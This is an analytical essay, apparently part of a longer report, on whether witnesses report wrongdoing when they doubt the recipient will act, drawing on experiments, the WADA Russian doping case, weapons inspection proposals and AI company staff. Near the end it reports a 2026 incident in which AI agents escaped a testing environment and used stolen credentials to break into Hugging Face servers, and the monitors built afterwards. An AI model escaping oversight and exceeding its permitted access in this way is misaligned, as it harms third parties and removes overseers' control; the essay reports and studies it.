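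Mechtenberg and colleagues did not recommend this stricter rule as a policy, because real whistleblowers may wait years for someone to establish the truth. In *Heinisch v. Germany*, a geriatric nurse had correctly reported misconduct by her employer, but several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

Investigators may also miss real misconduct. In another version of the game, with the same strict rule, investigations uncovered it only 70 percent of the time. Productive employees reported 76 percent of real misconduct, compared with 80 percent when investigations were always accurate. Unproductive employees reported 86 percent, compared with 92 percent. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

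This is one of the few tests of what happens when the recipient becomes less able to establish the truth. The weak reaction is notable because a failed investigation also left the employee without protection. But an investigator who succeeds 70 percent of the time is still fairly capable, so the result is weak evidence of how witnesses act when they think the recipient has almost no chance of proving anything.

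The damage from false reports depends on how many people gain from making them. In the game, many employees could gain from lying, because half of them were about to lose their jobs and there was no penalty. The main evidence from outside the laboratory is ambiguous. The US agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints of retaliation dismissed 56 percent of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. A complaint can fail because the employee lacks proof or misunderstood the law, so this figure does not measure how many complaints were dishonest.

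### Potholes and uncollected waste

Public complaint systems have two advantages over laboratory games: the problems are real, and researchers can see whether the same person complains again. The disadvantage is that people rarely fear retaliation for reporting problems such as potholes.

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, used 399,364 observations from FixMyStreet, a British website where people report local problems such as damaged roads. They studied what they call objective efficacy, meaning whether taking part actually has an effect, and not just whether people think it does. A successful first report was associated with a 57 percent higher probability of making a second. This increase is relative, so if 20 percent of people with an unsuccessful first report made a second, about 31 percent of those with a successful one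 would.

Success was not randomly assigned, so some of the 57 percent may come from differences between users. Suppose 500 careful users and 500 careless ones each make a first report. The council fixes 60 percent of the careful users' problems, because they give exact locations, and 20 percent of the careless users'. Forty percent of the careful users and 20 percent of the careless ones will report again, whatever the council does. Of the 400 people whose problem the council fixed, 35 percent then report again, compared with 27 percent of the others. People whose problem was fixed are therefore 31 percent more likely to report again, even though the fixes had no effect on whether anyone did.

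People who use such a website are also a selected group, because each of them thought at least one report was worth making. The data therefore leave out residents who never complain because they expect nothing from the council, and who are the closest equivalent to witnesses who stay silent.

Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, dealt with both problems in Kampala, Uganda. They approached people on the street, or through neighbors and local leaders, instead of waiting for volunteers, and randomly chose which neighborhoods would get a response. The private companies that the city authority had hired to collect waste were supposed to provide a collection point within 500 meters of every household, but had almost entirely failed to. Residents knew where waste was piling up, which the authority often didn't.

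The researchers recruited one group of residents in November 2015 and another in June 2016. Over eight weeks from July to August 2016, both groups received 15 text messages asking about waste. In the neighborhoods chosen for a response, residents also got several messages a week explaining that the authority was using their reports to plan its work, and a phone call halfway through. The authority drew up weekly action plans for these neighborhoods. Elsewhere, residents heard nothing back, and the authority received their reports only after the eight weeks ended.

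The response had a much larger effect on people recruited in 2015 than on those recruited in 2016. In the 2015 group, it raised the share who sent at least one usable report from 17.5 to 26.7 percent, and the number of reports per person by 79 percent. In the 2016 group, the share rose only from 34.4 to 38.8 percent, and the number of reports per person didn't clearly change. Across both groups, a response added about 0.36 reports per person over 15 questions, so most residents still ignored most messages.

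Buntaine and colleagues argue that people keep revising their beliefs about whether reporting is worth the effort, and that the earlier recruits had had longer to do so. But both groups received responses during the same eight weeks. Only the earlier recruits had already gone through a seven-week round of questions in 2015, before the program of responses began. The messages may therefore have worked mainly by winning back people who had started to lose interest. If so, a recipient with a poor record might gain more from becoming responsive than one that people have not yet reported to.

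The messages could also have worked simply as reminders. Buntaine and colleagues checked this by leaving out every report that arrived after the weekly messages went out, and the results were much the same. They could not tell whether the messages or the clean-ups mattered more, because the same neighborhoods received both.

Responding to reports also brought in more reports that the researchers had to clean up or discard, with the largest proportional increase in unusable ones. The prosecutor experiment had a similar problem, but residents of Kampala had much less to gain from a poor report. Answering the questions gave them a chance to win about $10 of phone credit in a weekly lottery, whether or not their neighborhood received responses. Encouraging people to report therefore seems to attract some weak reports even when it adds no new reward. The researchers' own staff sorted the reports,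 and an authority without that capacity might soon have fallen behind and become unresponsive again.

Some residents entered the program because a neighbor or local leader had nominated them as trustworthy, and others expected their local leader to announce their names at a public meeting. Neither form of social recognition had a clear effect on reporting. This is some evidence that results matter more than standing in the community, although it does not test private conscience, the expressive motive that whistleblowers mention most.

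Five weeks after the reporting period, residents who had received responses did not trust the government more than the others did, and were no more willing to volunteer to test another reporting service. They apparently learned that one text line was worth using but did not generalize this to the government as a whole. People may therefore doubt that an agency will act on serious faults even when it has a good record of correcting minor ones.

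These experiments support the direction of the effect among whistleblowers, but not an estimate of its size. In the decision rule, V and C are both small for a resident who sends a free text message about a pile of waste, so a modest change in the chance of success can decide whether she reports it. An accountant who might lose his job needs a much larger change if V is the same. But he may put a far higher value on stopping a major fraud, so each extra percentage point in the chance of success would be worth more to him.

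### What hotline records can show

People who report through company hotlines may have much more to lose. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The records, from a firm that runs reporting systems, include how much information people provided, how thoroughly managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended.

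The number of reports to a hotline, like the number of tips to a regulator, is hard to interpret, as Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* also notes. For example, one company might have 500 violations a year and another 125. If employees report 20 percent of violations at the first company and 80 percent at the second, both hotlines receive 100 reports.

Changes in the number of reports over time are just as ambiguous. If the first company started acting on reports, its employees might report 40 percent of violations instead of 20 percent, and the number of violations might fall from 500 to 250. The hotline would still receive 100 reports a year, and a manager looking only at that total would conclude that the reform had failed. Mechtenberg and colleagues give this ambiguity as a reason for running laboratory experiments, in which researchers can count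 the misconduct that nobody reports.

The share of reports that managers confirm is also hard to interpret as a measure of success. A low share may mean that managers dismiss uncomfortable reports, that employees send many weak ones, or that employees are confident enough to report suspicions they can't yet prove. Managers usually decide whether a report about their own company is correct, so companies with the worst managers may have the least reliable records.

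A more useful analysis would follow individual branches within a company. If managers confirmed a report in one branch and dismissed a similar one in another, researchers could compare how many reports came from each branch over the following year. They would also need an independent measure of misconduct, such as surprise audits, to tell whether an increase in reports came from greater willingness to report or from more misconduct.

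Some hotlines fail before anyone considers the report. In a field study of almost 250 firms, Soltes (2020) found at least one obstacle to reporting in 20 percent of cases, such as a disconnected phone line, an email that bounced or a link to the wrong page. In one case, the person who answered the phone did not know that it was the whistleblowing hotline. An employee who meets such an obstacle has good reason to doubt that the company will handle her report properly, and she never appears in the hotline's records.

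### Silence from the recipient and explained refusals

The recipient of a report is sometimes right not to act on it, because the witness misunderstood what she saw or the evidence is too weak. But if she hears nothing back, she can't tell whether the office investigated and found no wrongdoing or simply threw her report away.

Suppose a pharmacist thinks her hospital's safety office is equally likely to be careful or negligent. A careful office investigates every report and finds something to fix in 40 percent of cases, while a negligent one never fixes anything. She makes a report and sees no change. This would happen 60 percent of the time with a careful office and always with a negligent one, so she should think it 37.5 percent likely that the office is careful (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, divided by 0.3 + 0.5). After a second report with no visible change, the figure falls to about 26 percent.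 A careful office could therefore lose her confidence without making any mistakes.

A reply can prevent this if it includes details that a negligent office would find hard to provide, such as which shelves the inspectors checked, what they found and why the labels met the rules. A letter that only thanks her for her concern doesn't show that anyone investigated, because any office can send one. She can compare the details with what she knows, and she may also learn what kind of evidence would make her next report more useful. An explained refusal could therefore raise her confidence that the office took her seriously and was willing to act, even though nothing changed.

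The Kampala program combined messages with clean-ups because Buntaine and colleagues thought that residents would not believe messages without visible improvements, and would need the messages to connect improvements with their own reports. An office that refuses a request has no improvement to point to, so its explanation has to be convincing without one. The Kampala authority was offering to act, not explaining why it wouldn't, so the results are only indirect evidence for explained refusals.

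Explanations matter more when investigations are slow. A city can remove a pile of waste within a week, but a fraud investigation may take years with no visible progress. A reporter who hears only that the office has received her letter and assigned an investigator at least knows that her report has not been rejected. Regular updates like this would take most offices little effort, but they become less convincing each time if no result follows.

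Confidentiality limits what a recipient can explain. A detailed reply about an innocent suspect would expose him to gossip, and a reply about a continuing investigation could warn a guilty suspect if it leaked. A reply could also endanger the reporter, since a manager who finds a letter about shelf labels on the reporter's desk will know who complained. An office can partly avoid these problems by publishing anonymous summaries of old cases, including those in which it decided not to act, with its reasons. Future witnesses could then judge how the office treats reports without it having to write to current ones.

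## Insiders who turned to international bodies

Insiders who consider writing to an international body have more reason than most witnesses to doubt that it can act. A manager who receives a hotline report can usually correct the problem herself, but an international body has to work through its member states or federations, one of which may be responsible for the wrongdoing. In sport, a Russian official wrote to the World Anti-Doping Agency for years before it investigated. There is less evidence about international bodies from insiders in secret weapons programs, because the best known of them told newspapers or a foreign government instead.

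### Two hundred emails about Russian doping

Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya was an international 800-meter runner. During the Vancouver Winter Olympics in February 2010, he reported a secret doping program in Russia to several officials of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), the global regulator of doping in Olympic sports. They listened but took no action, according to Play the Game's *When the silence of sport was broken*. Over the next three years he sent WADA 200 emails and 50 letters, by his own count. WADA told him it lacked the power to investigate inside Russia, as Sports Illustrated's *'60 Minutes:' WADA received 200 emails from whistleblower* (2016) reports.

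Stepanov also had reason to doubt that the agency wanted to act. He told the New York Times that everyone was telling him WADA did not fight doping and was really about politics (the newspaper's investigation also appeared in the Deccan Herald as *Turning blind eye*). He kept writing, but in SBS's *Whistleblower nearly aborted efforts to expose Russian doping*, he recalls calling himself an idiot as he fell asleep, especially after each major competition.

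In 2013 Yuliya Stepanova received a two-year ban for abnormalities in her biological passport, a record of an athlete's test results over time. She wrote to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) herself that February, according to *Yuliya Stepanova und Vitali Stepanov*, a page in a German doping archive. WADA's chief investigator, Jack Robertson, told her and her husband, Vitali Stepanov, to contact Hajo Seppelt, a journalist at the German broadcaster ARD. In SBS's *WADA knew about Russian doping for years*, Stepanov says a WADA official told him that the best advice he could offer was to go to the media. Several people at WADA said that Robertson also leaked information about the case to Seppelt after the agency's inquiry into Russia had stalled.

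ARD broadcast Seppelt's *Top-secret Doping* (2014) on December 3, 2014, and within weeks WADA set up an independent commission. The following November its members, Pound, McLaren and Younger (2015), delivered *The Independent Commission Report #1*, which accused Russia of widespread doping with government support. By then almost six years had passed since Stepanov's first conversation in Vancouver.

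### Unable, unwilling or unconvinced

WADA's president, Craig Reedie, attributed the delay to a lack of power. According to PBS's *World Anti-Doping Agency leader said he lacked authority to pursue Russia*, he told a US senator in July 2016 that the agency's investigative powers had expanded only in early 2015, when a new anti-doping code took effect, and that its practice before then was to assist governments and local authorities. WADA's longtime director general, David Howman, remembered thinking that the agency could not be the police.

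Arne Ljungqvist, a vice president of WADA from 2008 to 2013, blamed a lack of will. He said the agency could have investigated but always had an excuse, and that it shelved the matter because it was too political. Five days after the broadcast, the head of the US anti-doping agency wrote to WADA and insisted that WADA already had the authority to investigate. WADA had employed Robertson to work on investigations since 2011, more than three years before its explicit power to investigate took effect.

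An email that Reedie sent to a Russian anti-doping official after the broadcast also suggests some reluctance to investigate. According to DW, he expressed regret for the problems that ARD's reports had caused between WADA and the Russian government, and said that other national agencies had pressed WADA to investigate. But a president who needed Russia's cooperation might have written a similar email even if he intended to investigate thoroughly.

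Reedie also argued that the evidence had been too weak. According to Sports Integrity Initiative, he dismissed Stepanov's early information as a "casual connection" and said the whistleblowers took almost four years to provide the corroboration an investigation needed.

WADA might have been powerless, reluctant or unconvinced. Stepanov could have collected more documents for an unconvinced agency, but they would have been wasted on a powerless one. Going to a journalist made sense in all three cases, because Seppelt needed no legal authority to broadcast and the publicity put pressure on WADA. But publicity was not certain to work, since a British newspaper's 2013 report of systematic cheating in Russian athletics had drawn little reaction.

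The outcome does not show which explanation was right, because the film and the new code came within a month of each other. If WADA had gained its powers two years before the film and still done nothing, a lack of will would be the obvious explanation.

WADA's admission that it lacked power may have helped Stepanov more than a polite acknowledgment would have. It gave him less reason to write to the agency and more reason to look for another recipient. A WADA employee then suggested one. Near and Miceli expected people to leave an organization's own channels when those channels looked ineffective. Stepanov instead moved from one outside recipient to another, for much the same reason.

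### An email that reached the accused

Darya Pishchalnikova, a Russian discus thrower who had won silver at the London Olympics, emailed WADA in December 2012. She wrote that Russian sports and anti-doping officials had directed her to take banned drugs. She also accused the director of Russia's anti-doping laboratory of swapping athletes' urine for clean samples, and said she had proof. A WADA lawyer sent the email to three top officials and called the accusations "relatively precise", but the agency did not open an inquiry.

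The New York Times reported that WADA sent the email to Russian sports officials. WADA disputes this, and told Sports Integrity Initiative that it followed protocol by forwarding the email to the IAAF, the world governing body for track and field, which then referred the information to the Russian federation. In both accounts, her accusations reached officials of the system she was accusing.

Four months after she wrote, the Russian federation banned her for ten years. The IAAF had already suspended her from October 31 over a failed drug test, and because it was her second offense she could have received a life ban, according to The Moscow Times' *Olympian Fails Drug Test, Now Faces Life Ban* (2012). She might therefore have received the same ten years if she had never written. But another athlete who heard about the case couldn't rule out retaliation, and might decide that writing to WADA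 was dangerous as well as useless.

Her situation also made her easy to doubt. In the same month as the email, The Moscow Times reported that she denied any wrongdoing, and athletes who face long bans can benefit from helping investigators. But officials could check her claims without trusting her. WADA had recently flagged the same laboratory for suspicious test results, and her claim about swapped urine offered a possible explanation for them.

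### The tip line and its numbers

In March 2017 WADA opened a tip line, Speak Up!, according to the Associated Press. WADA's head of investigations, Günter Younger, promised that investigators would fully examine allegations and that WADA would keep whistleblowers informed if they had a contract with it, according to Infobae's *WADA launches the Speak Up digital platform* (2021), a later repost of the announcement. Under the contract, WADA may also ban a whistleblower for four years for providing false information, Sports Integrity Initiative reports.

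The line received 209 reports by the end of 2017, about five a week. By October 2018 WADA had registered 400 cases, and Younger said the amount of information had overwhelmed him. He added that many of the whistleblowers were Russian and were glad to have someone to talk to. He also said that more and more people were coming forward, but the published totals suggest a fairly steady flow. The agency had received 214 cases by the end of 2017, about 21 a month since March, and registered about 20 a month over the next nine and a half months. The comparison is approximate, partly because Sports Integrity Initiative dates the launch to May.

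These figures do not show how much the tip line increased reporting, since they start when the line opened. Even with an earlier figure, the effects of the secure channel and the new investigative powers would be hard to separate. By 2017 athletes had also seen whistleblowers' evidence lead to sanctions against a powerful country. That probably made them more confident that WADA was willing and able to act, but no one seems to have asked them both before and after the sanctions.

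Seppelt, a journalist, said that athletes sent five to seven alerts a week to his own tip service, SportLeaks, which is about as many as the official line received. Some athletes may have trusted him more because he had exposed the Russian program. Others may have wanted publicity, or sent the same information to both.

WADA can't investigate most of the cases it receives. An audit in April 2018 found that Younger's department, which had seven staff, could process 12 percent of the cases referred to it. In September he put the figure at under 20 percent. Most of the others go to national anti-doping agencies or sports federations. The auditors thought that these bodies could and should handle many of them, but warned that WADA could lose credibility if a lack of resources made its choice of cases look arbitrary. For a whistleblower whose own federation is involved in the doping, having the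 case forwarded is much worse than getting a slow reply. WADA would need to know which national bodies it could trust, which may be what the whistleblower is trying to tell it.

Russia's case made the shortage worse. The Durango Herald describes a later audit that praised the quality of the investigators' work but found an "acute" lack of resources. The investigators could not process all the other information that came in because they were examining a vast archive of Russian doping data. Pursuing one famous case can therefore show that an agency is willing to act, but also cause it to neglect later tips. Even so, the line has produced results. WADA (2020) describes the 2018 investigations as fruitful, including those into the International Biathlon Union and into doping in Kenyan athletics.

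UK Anti-Doping, a national agency, received 75 reports in 2021, the first full year of its reporting service, then 110, 184 and 211 in the next three years, and 185 in 2025. The agency's *Standing up to doping* presents this as a sign of growing confidence, which it may be, but the pandemic disrupted sport in 2021, and any new service takes time to become known. Of the 27 sanctions the agency published in 2023, over 40 percent, or at least 11, followed reports from the sports community and the public, according to its *Louder whistle*. The agency received 184 reports that year. An athlete who knew these figures would have a rough idea of what a report might achieve, which Stepanov never had.

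### What weapons inspectors can do with a tip

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the nuclear material that states declare to it. It may also use information from other sources, including foreign governments, satellite images and published documents. A technician's letter could therefore help its inspectors decide what to ask about, but would not by itself give them access to a building.

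If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection beyond the routine ones. By 2020 it had used this power in only two countries. In 1992 it inspected Romania at the request of the government that had replaced a dictatorship. In 1993 it asked North Korea for access to two sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors thus got access only where the government wanted them. Other states could still infer from North Korea's refusal that something was probably wrong, but the refusal did not correct anything.

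The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a stronger formal power. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The organization's executive council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. But individuals can't demand an inspection, so a chemist who reports a hidden laboratory must rely on a government to take up her case. No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997.

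It is hard to know what an insider should conclude when governments never use their power to demand a challenge inspection. Routine inspections and quiet talks may have dealt with most suspicions, but governments may also be unwilling to accuse one another in public, or may fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. An insider would probably learn more from a single challenge inspection that found something than from the wording of the treaty.

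Biological weapons have no comparable inspectorate. The 1972 convention that bans them contains no system for verifying that states comply.

### Whom the weapons insiders told

Three of the best-known insiders from secret weapons programs took their information elsewhere.

| Insider | What he exposed | Whom he told | Inspectors with authority at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordechai Vanunu, technician | Nuclear weapons work at Dimona, Israel | *The Sunday Times*, 1986 | None at Dimona, because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
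| Vladimir Pasechnik, institute director | The Soviet biological weapons program | The British government, after defecting in 1989 | None, because the convention has no inspectorate |
| Vil Mirzayanov, chemist | Soviet and Russian work on new nerve agents | The Russian press, 1991 and 1992 | None, because the chemical weapons inspectorate did not yet exist |

Vanunu and Mirzayanov suffered for what they did. Israeli agents abducted Vanunu in Rome before the newspaper published his story, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Russian authorities arrested Mirzayanov in 1992 and dropped the case in 1994.

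None of these men bypassed an international inspectorate with authority over the site, so their choices are very weak evidence of whether they trusted such inspectors or thought them useless. The cases do show that insiders will sometimes take great risks to expose a weapons program when no official international channel exists.

Pasechnik's information may have had the most immediate effect. Britain and the United States used it to press the Soviet leadership, and their experts visited Soviet biological sites in January 1991. Rival governments have an interest in acting on such a report, so an insider might doubt their motives but not their willingness to act. Newspapers have less leverage. Mirzayanov's disclosures were public by 1992, but the members of the chemical weapons treaty did not add the family of nerve agents he had described to its list of controlled chemicals until 2019, the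 year after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England.

### The insiders nobody hears about

Stepanov's case shows that a person can keep reporting for years while doubting that the recipient will act. How common such persistence is can't be judged from his case, because an official who wrote to WADA twice and gave up would probably have remained unknown.

The public might never have learned of Pishchalnikova's email to WADA. The independent commission left it out of its published report, and it became public only in 2016, more than three years after she sent it. WADA's files may contain other messages that no journalist has seen, and people who never wrote are even harder to find.

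Studying only those who spoke can hide how much doubt discourages reporting. Suppose that 1,000 people know about secret weapons programs. Of these, 900 think inspectors would do nothing, and 1 percent of them come forward. The other 100 think inspectors would act, and 5 percent of them come forward. The people who trust the inspectors are five times as likely to speak, but a historian who studied only the whistleblowers would find nine who had doubts and five who had none, and might conclude that doubt does not keep people quiet.

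Interviews conducted years later are also less reliable because people know how their story ended. Stepanov described his doubts after his evidence had brought down the Russian system. If WADA had opened an inquiry in 2010, he might have remembered being confident from the start.

### "Inspection by the people"

Disarmament researchers considered relying on insiders long before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. In *Inspection for Disarmament*, a Columbia University study of how to check a ban on weapons production, Melman (1958) called the idea "inspection by the people". A treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect those who did and help them move abroad if necessary. The inspectorate would constantly post test letters to itself to find out whether a government was intercepting reports. RAND's *Psychological inspection*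 (1960) similarly proposed looking to people rather than places for evidence of violations.

Melman's main argument was that a secret missile program would involve thousands of people, and a single defector could reveal it. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles would take between 40,000 and 80,000 years of labor. If 5,000 people know about a program and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is over 99 percent.

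But people's decisions may not be independent. If all 5,000 think the inspectorate is powerless, or that it will forward their letters to their government, they may all stay silent for the same reason. Melman recognized other limits. Many workers don't know what their parts are for, governments can appeal to ideology, and a regime that rules by terror may silence even people who hate the program.

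The sociologist William Evan arranged a six-country poll for the study in March 1958 to find out whether citizens would cooperate. Interviewers first asked whether people favored a worldwide organization that would regularly inspect all nations to make sure none made nuclear weapons or missiles. They then asked whether each person should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them. Finally, they asked whether respondents would themselves report someone in their country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

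| Country | People interviewed | Favor the organization | Favor a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall with each question, as the personal sacrifice grew. It did in most countries, but in the United States it rose. Americans who explained their answers often said that citizens should obey the law, which suggests that a legal duty might persuade some people who doubt the organization.

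In every country, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report, as the decision rule would predict.

The pollsters didn't ask whether respondents thought the organization would act on a report. Their first question said it would "make sure" nobody built the weapons, so respondents were imagining an effective organization. The poll may therefore show how many people say they would report to an effective inspectorate, but it can't show how many a weak one would deter. A better poll would describe a powerful inspectorate to half of the respondents and a powerless one to the other half.

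The third question was also easy to answer in the abstract. It referred to "someone" making weapons, which could mean a criminal gang as easily as one's own government, and it did not mention prison or the loss of a job. Melman thought even half the stated support would be a massive obstacle to cheating, but laboratory experiments have since found a much larger gap between what people say they would do and what they do. Evan accepted that opinions on such a new question might be weak. His poll also left out the Soviet Union and its allies, where Melman expected inspection by the people to be least reliable.

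Scientists and engineers were more likely than other respondents to say they would report (84 percent compared with 69 percent), but there were only 51 of them across all six countries. If most were American, the gap could largely reflect nationality, because 80 percent of all American respondents said they would report.

### Who would check the reports?

Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, listed four conditions for inspection by the people. Enough people must be willing to report, they must have a safe way to do it, they must be able to recognize a violation, and the authority must be able to determine whether a report is true. He thought willingness would be the hardest to secure, because people tend to do nothing when a treaty and their government command different things. His list does not include the authority's willingness to act, which WADA's critics thought the agency lacked.

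Portnoy worried that false reports, some of them deliberate, would overwhelm the authority. He pointed to the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 95 percent without asking the accused government to comment. Only about 18 cases went on to a court or a committee of ministers. Such screening keeps an office's workload manageable, but potential reporters who see only the totals may conclude that the office ignores nearly everyone.

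He also suggested passing reports to a rival power, which could check them against its own intelligence. The rival would be interested, so an insider would have less reason to fear that nobody would follow up. But she would knowingly be reporting to her country's adversary. Even a person ready to help a neutral inspectorate might see that as treason, and a court might agree.

The idea had already fallen out of favor when Portnoy wrote, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative later linked its decline to the rise of satellites. The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived it after the Cold War. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) used that term for involving the whole community, not only technical experts, in checking compliance with a treaty. He thought technology could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but not their complete elimination, because even a few hidden warheads would give a state great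 power. Citizens would fill the gap, under national laws that made reporting to an international authority both a right and a duty, so that it no longer counted as treason. He listed Vanunu's long prison sentence among his examples of how states treated disloyalty.

Rotblat came close to making perceived efficacy a condition of the scheme. He wrote that an authority able to ensure compliance was essential, and he expected a United Nations agency to inspire enough confidence in its effectiveness. He had some grounds for this in the early 1990s, since the end of the Cold War had raised the UN's standing. But he offered no evidence that citizens shared his confidence, and he relied on the 1958 poll to show that enough of them would report.

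Rotblat also described the poll as more reliable than it was. He wrote that the samples matched the national populations by sex and age, and that men and women gave the same answers. But Evan had reported that women were badly underrepresented in the Indian sample, as were people over fifty in the Japanese sample. In India, 69 percent of the men but only 44 percent of the women said they would report.

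Rotblat suggested that the authority might keep out hoaxes by disregarding anonymous reports and punishing deliberately false ones. This would make the remaining reports more credible, but it would shut out the insiders with the most to fear. Ibrahim (2013) instead proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency create safe, anonymous ways for citizens and people in the nuclear industry to report. An authority could compromise, and rely less on the sender's honesty, by accepting an anonymous report only if it contained something inspectors could check, such as the location of a building or the serial number of a machine.

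More recent work has moved away from insiders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014) redefined Rotblat's term as the use of information that people and expert communities already produce, such as social media posts and commercial satellite images. It explicitly avoided relying on citizens to become whistleblowers. This removes the need to persuade frightened insiders that someone will act on their reports, but it also gives up information that only they have. A satellite image may show a new building and its power lines without showing what the people inside are doing. Proposals for AI agreements have brought insiders back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programs among six layers of verification, but describes the programs' effectiveness as unclear.

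## What happened when AI company employees raised concerns

There is little direct evidence of what staff at the leading AI companies expect from reporting a concern, and most of it comes from interviews by one small nonprofit. Staff can also judge from recent events. In 2026, employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could read that executives had rejected a warning from two colleagues about safety testing, and that the company had then fired three researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. But after several insiders at other technology companies went public, their employers changed something.

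### What insiders told interviewers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, has interviewed current and former employees of the leading developers. In 2025 it reported that AI employees suspected raising a concern would be ineffective or make their working lives harder. It also found that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system.

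This is weak evidence of futility. AIWI published the finding without saying how many people it had interviewed or how many held either view, and the finding groups futility and fear together with an "or". Neither of the two insiders it quoted said that a report would achieve nothing. One knew little about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. The other expected a formal report to bring subtle, indirect consequences, though probably not dismissal. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. AIWI had a fairly good impression of the system at one or more of the companies.

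AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels are available. AIWI has promised to publish a report.

The sample will consist of volunteers, so employees with a grievance may be overrepresented and the most frightened may not take part. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to screen out impostors. This contradiction might deter nervous employees from responding. The survey will be most useful if it asks the same questions of people who raised a concern and people who kept one to themselves. The Merit Systems Protection Board did not do this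 when it asked federal employees for their reasons.

### The warning about unmonitored tests

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to a New York Times account that also appeared in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards.

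The executives seem to have understood the warning, and they had the authority to order more monitoring, but they put the release date first. A colleague who reads the account therefore has good reason to think that OpenAI's leaders can fix such a problem but may not be willing to.

The account contains no sign that anyone punished the two employees for their emails. They were not authorized to speak publicly, so they may have feared the consequences of talking to a newspaper, but that risk is different from the risk of writing to their own managers. The case is evidence of futility, but it provides almost no evidence about fear of using internal channels.

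It is also only one case, and it became news because the models later broke out. Suppose staff sent executives 40 safety warnings in a year and the executives acted on 30. If one of the ten rejected warnings came before a public disaster, newspapers would report that one and ignore the rest. Employees who had seen the 30 successes would have more confidence in their managers than readers would. The public doesn't know how OpenAI handled its other warnings, although independent security researchers who reported bugs in its systems said the company had initially disregarded them too.

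*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the breach, by the end of October, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It had also built new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance when the company replayed the incident to test them. An employee could conclude that executives respond to disasters but not to emails raising concerns, or that they have learned from this breach and would take the next email more seriously.

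### Three dismissals and a disputed reason

Around the time the New York Times published its account, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

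OpenAI has not publicly said which rules each researcher broke. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and Chan describe the researchers' own accounts. Balesni's account of the reason comes from an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). METR, listed in the table, is the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

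| Researcher | Work | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had access from earlier recruiting work and had asked for its removal |
| Balesni | Commitments between companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material |

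Other reports describe a search for a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had another reason to worry about secrecy at the time, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

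It is unclear whether this was whistleblowing. The researchers say they were talking to outsiders as part of their work. OpenAI says they mishandled its secrets, but even if they did, nobody has shown that they meant to expose wrongdoing. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to the company on October 29 and called them "apparent whistleblowers".

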